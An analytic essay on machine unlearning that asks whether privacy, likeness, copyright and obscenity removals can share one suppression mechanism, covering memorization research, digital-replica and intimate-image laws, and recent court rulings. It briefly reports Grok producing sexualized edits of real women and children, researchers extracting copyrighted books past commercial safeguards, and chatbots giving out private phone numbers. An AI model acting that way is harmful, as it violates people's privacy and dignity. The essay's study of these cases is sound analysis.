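# Should privacy, copyright and obscenity removals from generative models share one technical mechanism?

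## What it means to remove something from a generative model

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new text, images, sound or video of the same kind as the examples in its training data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous collections of material, much of it copied from the web, and those collections contain things that somebody later wants removed, such as a home address, a novel or a family photograph. Computer scientists call this problem machine unlearning. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the term now covers two goals, taking information out of a model and keeping information out of its outputs. When they searched a preprint server in December 2024, they found 810 papers on the subject, more than half of them from that year.

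Developers face four kinds of demand. Some people want an end to models' realistic imitations of their face, body or voice, usually called digital replicas in law. Copyright owners object to a model reproducing their works, and sometimes to it containing them at all. Individuals can ask a company to erase their personal data under data-protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Criminal law forbids child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and, in some countries, certain obscene material, whether or not anyone complains.

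### How training turns data into weights

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains to lawyers that these are the strengths of the connections between nodes arranged in layers. To produce text, a program splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the layers and gets a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

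Training sets the model's weights, which start out more or less random. A training program takes a stretch of text, such as "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", an example from Cooper and colleagues. It computes the model's prediction for each token from the tokens before it, measures how far off the predictions are, and shifts the weights slightly to make the real text more probable. Then it moves on to the next stretch. After trillions of tokens, each weight is its starting value plus a vast number of small shifts. Some came from Susan's sentence, and the rest came from other text, such as recipes, court filings and other people's phone numbers.

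A model's weight file has no separate entry for each training example that someone could delete. In a customer database, Susan's number sits in a row that a clerk can erase without touching anyone else's. The sentence containing her number is just as easy to erase from the training dataset, provided someone finds it. But training mixes that sentence's contribution into weights that also encode everything else the model learned, and researchers have no general way to subtract it. The sure way to undo it is to remove the sentence from the dataset and train the model again from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for large models.

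### Memorizing and generalizing

A model can closely reproduce some of the text it was trained on, which is called memorization, but most training text leaves no trace that anyone could read back. Memorization depends heavily on how often the text occurs. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models for studying memorization, trained on data with varying amounts of planted book passages and biographies. It shows that a password occurring once in a small collection leaves a stronger trace than the same password in a larger one. The trace of text seen early in training can also fade if the text never appears again.

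Generalization is the other thing training produces: patterns that hold across many examples, such as what a phone number looks like. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a measure from information theory. A text to which a model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode with that model's help. They compare the model under study with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge:

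memorized bits = log₂(p_model / p_reference), or zero where the reference model does at least as well.

A reference model that has learned the format of phone numbers, but has no information about Susan's, gives each of her ten digits a probability of about one in ten, so encoding her number takes about 33 bits. If the model under study gives the correct digits a combined probability of one half, encoding them takes only 1 bit, and that model has memorized about 32 bits about Susan. By contrast, a reference model that can do arithmetic already gives a high probability to the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰, an example from the paper. The measured memorization is therefore close to zero, even if the calculation and its answer were both in the training data.

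By this measure, GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights. If the figure carries over to the 8-billion-weight model they mention, that model could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in two thousand of its roughly 7 terabytes of training text. Most of what it learns from its data must therefore be general. But the average is a poor guide to how much of any single item a model has memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Cooper and colleagues extracted an entire Harry Potter book of more than 300 pages, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

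Extraction means getting a model to output data it has memorized. Cooper insists on distinguishing this from memorization itself, which is a fact about the model, since some memorized data never appears in its outputs. Researchers still use extraction as their main evidence of memorization, but it can give false positives. A chatbot that repeats a sentence from its prompt hasn't shown that it memorized the sentence, and a short match can be coincidence. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words. A good check is to run the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen. *RECAP* (2025) did this with books published after a model's training had ended and got no valid extractions, but it readily extracted text from books known to be in the training data.

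The 50-token rule works better for novels than for phone numbers. A ten-digit number is far shorter than 50 tokens, but its digits are arbitrary, so a blind guess at Susan's number would succeed about once in ten billion tries. If neither the prompt nor an outside source supplied the number, a correct answer is good evidence that the model's weights contain it.

### The model and the system around it

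That condition about outside sources matters because people hardly ever use a bare model. They use a system, which combines the model (the weights) with prompts, filters, an interface and often a web search.

In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes how Fernando, a Spanish engineer, got at least eight calls and messages from strangers between August and October 2026. One wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, and another wanted a used mountain bike. In the cases Fernando could trace, Google's Gemini had usually given his number as the contact for a business, and ChatGPT had done so once. It is unlikely that the chatbots invented the same number at random for such different businesses. But the number could have come from the model's weights or from a web page that the system looked up, and we can't tell which from the replies alone.

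For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his phone number. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, but ChatGPT gave a real number he had used for years, apparently from a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016. If ChatGPT retrieved the number from that PDF, removing his data from the model's weights would not have stopped it from giving the number out.

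A remedy can involve removal or suppression. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on the weights. Suppression makes chosen content less likely as output, whether or not the weights still hold it. Developers can suppress content by adjusting the weights or by filtering prompts or replies. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, only the adjustment is included in the download, because the person who downloads the weights decides what system to build around them.

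### Three standards for one phone number

If Susan complains and the developer reports that it has dealt with the matter, it could mean that it has met any of three standards. Non-output means that the system does not give her number to users. Non-memorization means that nobody can recover the number from the weights by reasonable means, even with the filters off. Provable deletion means that someone can show that her data no longer influences the weights. A model that cannot recite the number may still fail this last standard, because her sentence shifted the weights during training and nobody has undone the shift.

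These can't be ranked from weak to strong, because meeting the last does not mean meeting the others. The table shows two remedies for Susan's number, neither of which meets all three.

| Standard | The developer blocks the ten digits in every reply | The developer retrains without her sentence but leaves web search on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-output | Met, as long as nobody gets round the block | Not met if a search turns up the number |
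| Non-memorization | Not met if the weights hold the number | Met, unless the developer missed another copy |
| Provable deletion | Not met | Met, if the training records are sound |

### Five mismatches

Cooper and colleagues describe five gaps between what people want from unlearning and what the methods deliver. The most familiar is that suppression does not replace removal. A chatbot that declines to give Susan's number may still have it stored in its weights, and a different prompt may bring it out. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that extraction of copyrighted books remained a risk in commercial products despite model and system safeguards. Cooper and colleagues think suppression would probably not satisfy a law that calls for actual deletion of training data.

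Removal does not guarantee suppression, either. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this by experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test on a small open model. The procedure is to find passages where the model, given the first 25 tokens, produces the next 25 exactly, delete every verbatim occurrence of a sample of them from the training data, and check whether a model trained on the remaining data can still complete them. Liu and colleagues found that it could complete some of them. Many of these were text that anyone could continue, such as a run of calendar dates or the letters of the alphabet, so the result is less alarming for Susan than it may seem. Cooper and colleagues say that a model might generate a phone number even after all the data about it has been removed. That is possible,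 but because the digits are arbitrary, the more realistic danger is that the developer overlooked a copy.

The problem is much worse for characters and likenesses, because deleting a list of files does not remove a subject that also appears in other files. CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because its training data included photographs that people had taken at places like Disney World and shared under those licences.

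A model is also distinct from its outputs. Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and counting unwanted replies, which is indirect evidence about the weights. Unwanted replies can appear even after a complete removal, because the user's prompt supplies information of its own. Cooper and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then enters the person's address and a few demographic facts, and the model correctly guesses something about the person's health. The guess harms the person's privacy even though the retrained model never used their records.

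A model's output is also distinct from how people use it. Susan's phone number can help a courier reach her or help someone harass her. Under US copyright law, a picture of Spiderman may be lawful in a parody but infringing on a T-shirt. Unlearning acts on the model or its outputs, but the facts that decide such cases often arise after the output is produced.

The last gap is collateral damage, which affects both removal and suppression. To ensure that an image model never draws Spiderman, a developer could remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and human figures, but the model would be much worse. A narrower removal would miss images of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Suppression can also work against the purpose of the request. To block Susan's number in replies, an operator may have to keep the number on a list, which is awkward if she asked for its deletion.

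### Why a single mechanism appeals

A single mechanism would still be very attractive to a company that faces all four kinds of demand. The company would build and pay for it once, handle every complaint through the same process, and give regulators and judges one thing to audit. It might also avoid having to retrain the model from scratch or scrap it. Suppression is the natural candidate because it is usually far cheaper than retraining, can be applied to a finished model, and can target a subject, such as a face or a character, as well as particular files.

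Cooper and colleagues give this idea some support, since they suspect that suppression is often what the interested parties care about. They also warn that general claims for unlearning are likely to be wrong, because each body of law has its own features. The question is whether one suppression technique can satisfy the law on likeness, copyright, personal data, and CSAM and obscenity. If it cannot, we also need to know which of these areas of law require the developer to go back to the training data.

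## Reading a demand about a person's likeness

A complaint about a likeness usually starts with an output, such as a video in which a teacher appears to sell diet pills, or a song in a singer's voice that he never recorded. In the United States, the main legal basis for such a complaint is the right of publicity, which lets people control how others exploit their identity. This right comes from state law, and its terms vary from state to state.

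California's courts use a four-part test from *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), in which Clint Eastwood sued the *National Enquirer*. The claimant must show that the defendant used her identity, to the defendant's advantage and without her consent, and that the use harmed her.

A person's identity covers more than a name or a photograph. When Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her, and a federal appeals court held in 1988 that Midler could sue. In 1992 the same court let the game-show hostess Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and a gown next to a letter board. Neither advertisement used the woman's name or picture. A developer that blocks only names would miss some of what the right of publicity covers, since a user can describe a hostess who turns letters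 and get a recognizable likeness of White.

The advantage need not be money under California's judge-made rule, but New York's Civil Rights Law is narrower, covering the use of a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. In July 2025 a federal court in Manhattan allowed two voice actors to pursue claims under that law against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI clones of their voices under other names.

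It is harder to say who has used the person's identity when a customer writes the prompt and posts the result, while the company runs the model and collects a subscription fee. The older cases help little, because the agencies working for Ford and Samsung themselves chose whom to imitate.

Likeness rights also have broad exceptions. News reports and parodies are generally lawful, and California protects works that transform a likeness. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the state's supreme court asked whether the celebrity's likeness was raw material for something new or the very substance of the work. The artist, who had sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, lost. Two years later, a comic-book publisher won after turning the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms. A photorealistic video of an actor doing what the actor normally does seems closer to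 the T-shirt, but the same video could be part of a satire or a news report about deepfakes. A developer rarely knows how a video will be used when the model produces it.

### Statutes written for digital replicas

The US Copyright Office examined these rules in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas* (2024) and concluded that the country needed a new federal law. State protection was inconsistent, and in some states it covered only commercial uses or people whose identity had commercial value. Copyright does not protect a face or a voice, and federal trademark law depends largely on whether consumers are confused. The Office recommended a right for everyone, famous or not, against the knowing distribution of realistic replicas without permission. It did not recommend liability for creating a replica alone, and it declined to recommend extending the right to artistic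 style.

Some legislatures have already acted.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone's name, photograph, likeness or voice, including a simulated voice, and some tools | In force since July 2024 |
| California, AB 1836 | Replicas of dead personalities in films, shows and recordings, for 70 years after death | In force since January 2025 |
| California, AB 2602, and a similar New York statute | Vague contracts that would let a replica do a performer's work | In force since January 2025 |
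| New York, Civil Rights Law section 50-f | Dead performers' replicas and some other commercial uses of the dead, for 40 years | In force since 2021, amended in December 2025 |
| Denmark, copyright amendment | Realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice, until 50 years after death | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |
| United States, NO FAKES Act | Highly realistic replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness, and some tools | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor in September 2026 |

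Tennessee's act matters most to developers because it covers software as well as recordings and images. It makes a company liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A website that offers clones of famous singers fits that description, but a general-purpose image model probably does not, because most of the images people make with it don't depict a particular person.

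The Danish proposal would forbid sharing realistic imitations of someone without their consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. Its planned start date has passed, so a developer with Danish users should check which version, if any, is in force.

### The NO FAKES bill

The most detailed US proposal, the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A replica must be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as the person. This right is narrower than the right of publicity and would not cover the robot in the Samsung advertisement.

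Under the bill, anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorized replica available to the public is liable. The same applies to anyone who knowingly offers a product that is primarily designed to produce unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", is marketed for that purpose, or has little other commercial use. If makers of other generators meet set conditions, a safe harbour protects them from being held liable for their users' replicas merely because they supplied the tool. A developer could therefore release a general-purpose open-weight model without being liable for every fake that someone makes with it. An app that undresses whoever is in an uploaded photo might also escape the rule on tools, because it does not target specific people.

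The rules are different for a service that hosts what its users post. The U.S. Senate bill makes such a service liable only after a notice or court order, or if it deliberately avoids receiving one. The notice must identify the person and give enough information to locate the material. To keep its safe harbour, the service must then remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible.

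Sites that mainly carry users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the digital fingerprint of the reported item. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, unique enough that a false match is practically impossible. If the teacher reports the diet-pill video and someone uploads it again the next day, the site can use the fingerprint to find and delete it. But a newly generated video of her selling cryptocurrency will have a different fingerprint, so she must send another notice. The bill imposes no general duty to look for replicas, so its takedown procedure applies to individual files and does not require a model to stop depicting her.

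Under the bill, labelling a replica as AI-made or unauthorized is not a defence either. A hosting service that has made no good-faith effort to comply faces $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work.

The main objection to the NO FAKES Act concerns lawful speech. Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress*, a campaign post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the bill adds another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The bill's sponsors have made some concessions. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt, identifies a new counter-notice procedure as the biggest change, because earlier drafts gave people no formal way to contest a removal. But the person who posted the material must sign in front of a notary, and the service must wait at least 14 days before restoring it, which may be too late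 for satire about current news.

Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz objected on free-speech grounds, although he had voted for the bill in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

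State law will therefore continue to matter even if the bill passes. The bill would preserve state claims over digital replicas if those claims existed on 2 January 2025, including claims under Tennessee's act and California's two statutes. New York's amendment dates from December 2025, so a court might have to decide how much of it survives.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour duty

The US does have a federal law on intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It covers real images and what it calls digital forgeries, meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture of an identifiable individual. The criminal ban on "knowingly publishing" such images without consent took effect at once, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to prepare for the rules that apply to them. Stricter criminal laws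 apply to sexual images of children.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform rules. A platform must have a removal request process that is open to people without an account. After a valid request, it has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC's guidance for businesses recommends hashing, a form of fingerprinting, to stop a removed image from reappearing. As with the NO FAKES bill, a newly generated image of the same person is not an identical copy.

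The act binds websites and apps that serve the public if they mainly provide a forum for users' content, as social networks do, or if they publish or host nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. It never mentions image generators as a category. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, written for AI companies, advises that coverage depends on what a platform allows users to do. A chatbot that returns a picture privately to one customer does not look much like a forum. But if the chatbot posts the picture as a public reply on a social network, the network must handle requests to remove it.

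The FTC has taken a broad view of the second group. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. In the template for the letters (FTC, 2026), staff write that they have reason to believe the recipient is a covered platform, but that this is not a formal determination. They single out one violation, the lack of a process for removing images that appear on the site. A nudify company could presumably fix that with a request form and prompt deletions while its model went on producing fakes, since the platform rules, at least, do not require the model to change.

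The agency also reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests, and it was still publicizing the site in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Platforms can learn little from warnings and complaint forms about what counts as a reasonable effort to find copies, and would learn much more from a contested case.

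### What the weights contain is not the test

Under all these laws, the test is whether people can recognize someone in an output. The contents of the weights may help explain how the model produced the output, but they do not determine whether the output breaks the law.

Suppose none of the teacher's photographs were in the training data of an image-editing model. A pupil uploads her picture from the school website and asks for a new outfit and a different background. The model has learned from other people's photographs how faces, cloth and light look, and it takes her features from the upload, so the result is plainly her. Retraining the model without her photographs would not prevent this, because it was never trained on them. Voice-cloning systems work in a similar way from a short recording, and a detailed description can be enough to produce a likeness of someone with a distinctive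 appearance.

A model can also produce a lookalike by accident. The NO FAKES bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance if the person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. A developer could not use this excuse against a film star.

Conversely, an actor's face may have left a strong trace in the weights, but if nobody receives a recognizable picture of the actor, there is normally no breach of likeness law. The training photographs may still be personal data, which raises separate questions under data-protection law.

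The laws on tools come closest to an exception. Hobbyists share small add-on files of weights that adapt an image model to one named celebrity. Such a file could easily count as a product designed to replicate a specifically identified person, and the remedy would be to take the whole file down. Even then, liability depends on the file's purpose, and the photographs it was trained on are only evidence of that purpose.

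The scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was mostly about uploaded photos. Around the end of 2025, people on Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter pictures that others had posted, often to put women in bikinis. Mike Masnick (2026), writing for the site Techdirt, recalls that Musk joined in by asking for a bikini picture of himself. Some of the people in the pictures were children. Grok's weights didn't have to contain any trace of these people, because the photo was already in the conversation.

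Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after assurances from the company.

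The new block worked poorly at first. When Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and their colleagues, it produced sexualized images in response to 45 of the first 55 prompts. In March an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with daily penalties for noncompliance. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban on publishing was already in force when the scandal broke, but X's duties as a platform under the Act had not yet begun.

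Lawmakers have since targeted the tools themselves. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, a critic of the company, thinks it has a good case because the law is far too broad. In the European Union, negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on nudifier applications to the AI Act, which reportedly starts on 2 December 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions. These bans apply to what a product does, so a developer would have to prevent nudifying edits regardless of who is in the photo.

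### Consent makes blocks reversible

A ban on sexualized edits can apply to everyone. Most other replicas are lawful if the person agrees, and people agree to some uses and refuse others. An actor might license her face to a studio for one film, reject every advertisement, and change her mind about fan videos next year. A developer that makes its model permanently unable to depict her stops unauthorized replicas but also prevents her from earning money from authorized ones.

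Under the NO FAKES bill, a system might have to handle detailed licensing rules. A living adult's licence must be written and signed, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and last no more than ten years. For a minor, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends at 18 at the latest. These rules do not apply where a union agreement covers replicas. Works made under a licence can stay in circulation on the same terms after it expires. After death, the right passes to heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time if they keep using the likeness publicly, up to 70 years after the death.

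A developer would therefore need a record of who may use each person's likeness, for what purpose and until when. It would also need a block that it can lift for one customer but not others, which is awkward to build into a single set of weights that serves everybody. A check in the surrounding system can look up the record for each request, but it doesn't restrict someone who has downloaded the weights.

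OpenAI tried a version of this with Sora, a video app it launched on 30 September 2025. Users could record their face and voice to create a "cameo", then choose whether only they, people they approved or everyone could put it in videos. They could later withdraw permission and remove videos that included them. Sora blocked videos of public figures who had not created a cameo, and at launch it refused uploaded photos of real people.

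The block failed to stop videos imitating the actor Bryan Cranston, which appeared soon after the launch although he had not opted in. On 20 October OpenAI said in a joint statement with Cranston, his union and several talent agencies that it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI required living people to opt in but left the families of the dead to opt out, often after seeing something they hated. It initially allowed depictions of historical figures, and users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October it paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other historical figures could also ask it to exclude those figures.

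OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app. While the app was running, withdrawing a cameo stopped new videos, and the person could delete existing ones from the app, but OpenAI could not control copies that others had already posted on other sites. The person had to ask each of those sites to take them down.

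## Reading a copyright demand

A novelist who tells a developer "your AI copied my book" could mean any of three copies. The developer probably saved a file of the book for training. The model's weights may contain some of the book's text. The chatbot may also have given users passages from the book, or something close to them. Copyright law treats these copies separately, so a developer can be liable for one and not the others. The law also differs between countries, so the developer needs to know which copy the novelist means and where it made each copy.

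### The training copy

In the United States, saving a whole book without permission reproduces it, and developers usually claim fair use as a defense. A court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use (especially whether it transforms the work), the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training language models on books was fair use. The *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Earlier that year a Delaware judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points to train a competing research tool. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative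 AI, so more rulings are likely.

The judge in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library. The company settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain its models. A complaint about the training copy concerns a file, and changing the model's weights afterwards cannot undo the copying.

European Union law has no general fair-use defence. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part, so a developer needs a specific exception. The important one is Article 4 of a 2019 directive, which covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data to find things such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rightholder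 has not opted out. For works on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The novelist should ask where the developer got her book and check whether she or her publisher had opted out.

### The output

To win a US copyright claim over a chatbot's output, the novelist must show that the text derives from her book and is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. Copyright protects her wording and, to some extent, her characters and the detailed development of her plot, but not her ideas or the facts she uses.

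The match need not be exact. In October 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT outputs that included a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. A filter that catches only word-for-word matches would miss that summary. But authors must point to particular outputs. As Lemley and Cooper recount, a California court threw out the claim that everything a model produces is an infringing derivative of the books it trained on.

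Filtering outputs can also help a developer defend the copies it made for training. Anthropic had already agreed with music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* to keep its filters on song lyrics. In *Bartz*, it had software between its models and its users to catch infringing text, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any had reached users. The judge assumed that the models held compressed copies of the books and still found the training to be fair use, but indicated that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. On that reasoning, a developer whose model had memorized books in its weights could still win if its filter worked.

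### Munich finds copies in the weights

The Munich Regional Court took a stricter view on 11 November 2025, when it decided a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT gave in reply to simple prompts, sometimes with invented words mixed in. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, ChatGPT did this without internet access, so the lyrics could not have come from a web search.

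The court rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models had learned only statistical patterns and that users were responsible for the replies they prompted. According to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026), it made no difference that the lyrics were present only as probability values spread over many weights, because the model could output them in recognizable form. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* notes that the judges treated the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o as a reproduction "in any form". The text-and-data-mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because the training had taken in the lyrics themselves, not just information about them.

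Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the court accepted the exception for training that does not lead to memorization, and that commentators who concluded it never covers AI training misread the ruling. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the judges for drawing broad conclusions about AI training from a few selected examples. This criticism has some force against their general remarks but much less against their findings on the nine songs, because it is hard to see how a model could produce long runs of correct lyrics offline unless its weights held them. OpenAI has appealed.

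The same chamber extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose software turns short prompts into songs. According to Conventus Law, Suno had trained on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including recordings of six compositions at issue, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered lyrics, a title and a style, and repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times.

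This time GEMA was suing over the music, not the lyrics, and its prompts gave no melody, harmony or rhythm. Lyrics constrain a tune a little, because a stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but a composer can set the same words to entirely different music. When the model produced the original melody, the court concluded that the melody must have come from the weights.

Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat law blog, uses a similar argument to conclude that models cannot store entire works verbatim. It relies on an estimate by Morris and colleagues that models store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could memorize about 450 megabytes, far less than its training data. But the plain text of a novel usually takes up less than a megabyte, so 450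 megabytes would have room for hundreds of novels. The Munich judges made much the same point about Suno, since GEMA had claimed only that the model held six works.

Suno also accused GEMA of provoking the matches. The court answered that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. That is true, but a chance match is more likely in 176 attempts than in one. A good test for coincidence would have been to enter the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training and see how often the right melody appeared. The court refused to appoint an expert, noting that Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation. Still, a coincidence on all six tunes seems very unlikely.

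The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners don't notice but is still a copy of the song. They held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover memorized works. They added that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno had lost the exception in any case, because it bypassed YouTube's protection against downloads and so had no lawful access.

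The court also held that merely offering the model to the public infringed copyright, because users could retrieve the memorized songs through the interface. That finding depended on the model producing the songs in response to open-ended prompts. A provider whose model produces a song only when a user steers it toward that song would have a better argument. Suno can appeal the ruling.

### London reaches the opposite result

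On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, were an infringing copy. Getty, which licenses photographs, had dropped two of its other main claims during the trial. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It dropped the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which was the result Getty wanted.

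Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK by making the model's weights available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of the work or had once contained one. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs.

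The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. The results conflict, but Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* emphasizes that the courts had very different evidence, as well as different laws on reproduction. GEMA showed particular songs coming out of the models. Getty's import argument did not depend on recovering particular photographs from the weights, because Getty thought it enough that making the model in the UK would have infringed. No English court has yet ruled on a model that has been shown to contain the claimant's work. ITLawCo's *Getty v Stability* expects rightholders to bring evidence of this next. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026, so the English position may change.

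### The first EU opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the issue for Germany and the other member states, but its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, may not do so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google's Gemini used articles from its news sites. It relies on a separate EU right over the online use of press publications and does not claim copyright in the articles. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned.

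Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. For completeness, he adds that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that he would still require lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. That requirement fits the Munich court's view of Suno's downloads, but his reading of the exception is hard to reconcile with the same court's suggestion that it might not cover training at all.

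Szpunar's discussion of training includes a part headed "The trained model in itself". This part is provisional authority at most, because Szpunar (2026) cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that his views on the hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they will not answer them, and the disagreement over weights will continue. The Court has not ruled, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

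The Advocate General's advice on outputs is firmer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, sets out two questions: whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and whether the reply merely relates facts or reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. In his view, the provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter the copying credibly and effectively.

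Gemini fetches these articles from the web when a user asks about them, so the remedy would be to control what it retrieves or how it replies, not to retrain it.

### A functional test for the United States

US courts have not yet decided whether memorized text makes the weights a copy. Some have dismissed the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which someone has fixed a work and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A hard drive holding the weights is a material object, and a computer can sometimes reproduce a book from it. But the same prompt may produce the book one time and something else the next, which makes the definition harder to apply.

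Lemley and Cooper find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic, although by July 2026 he was not working for any clients.

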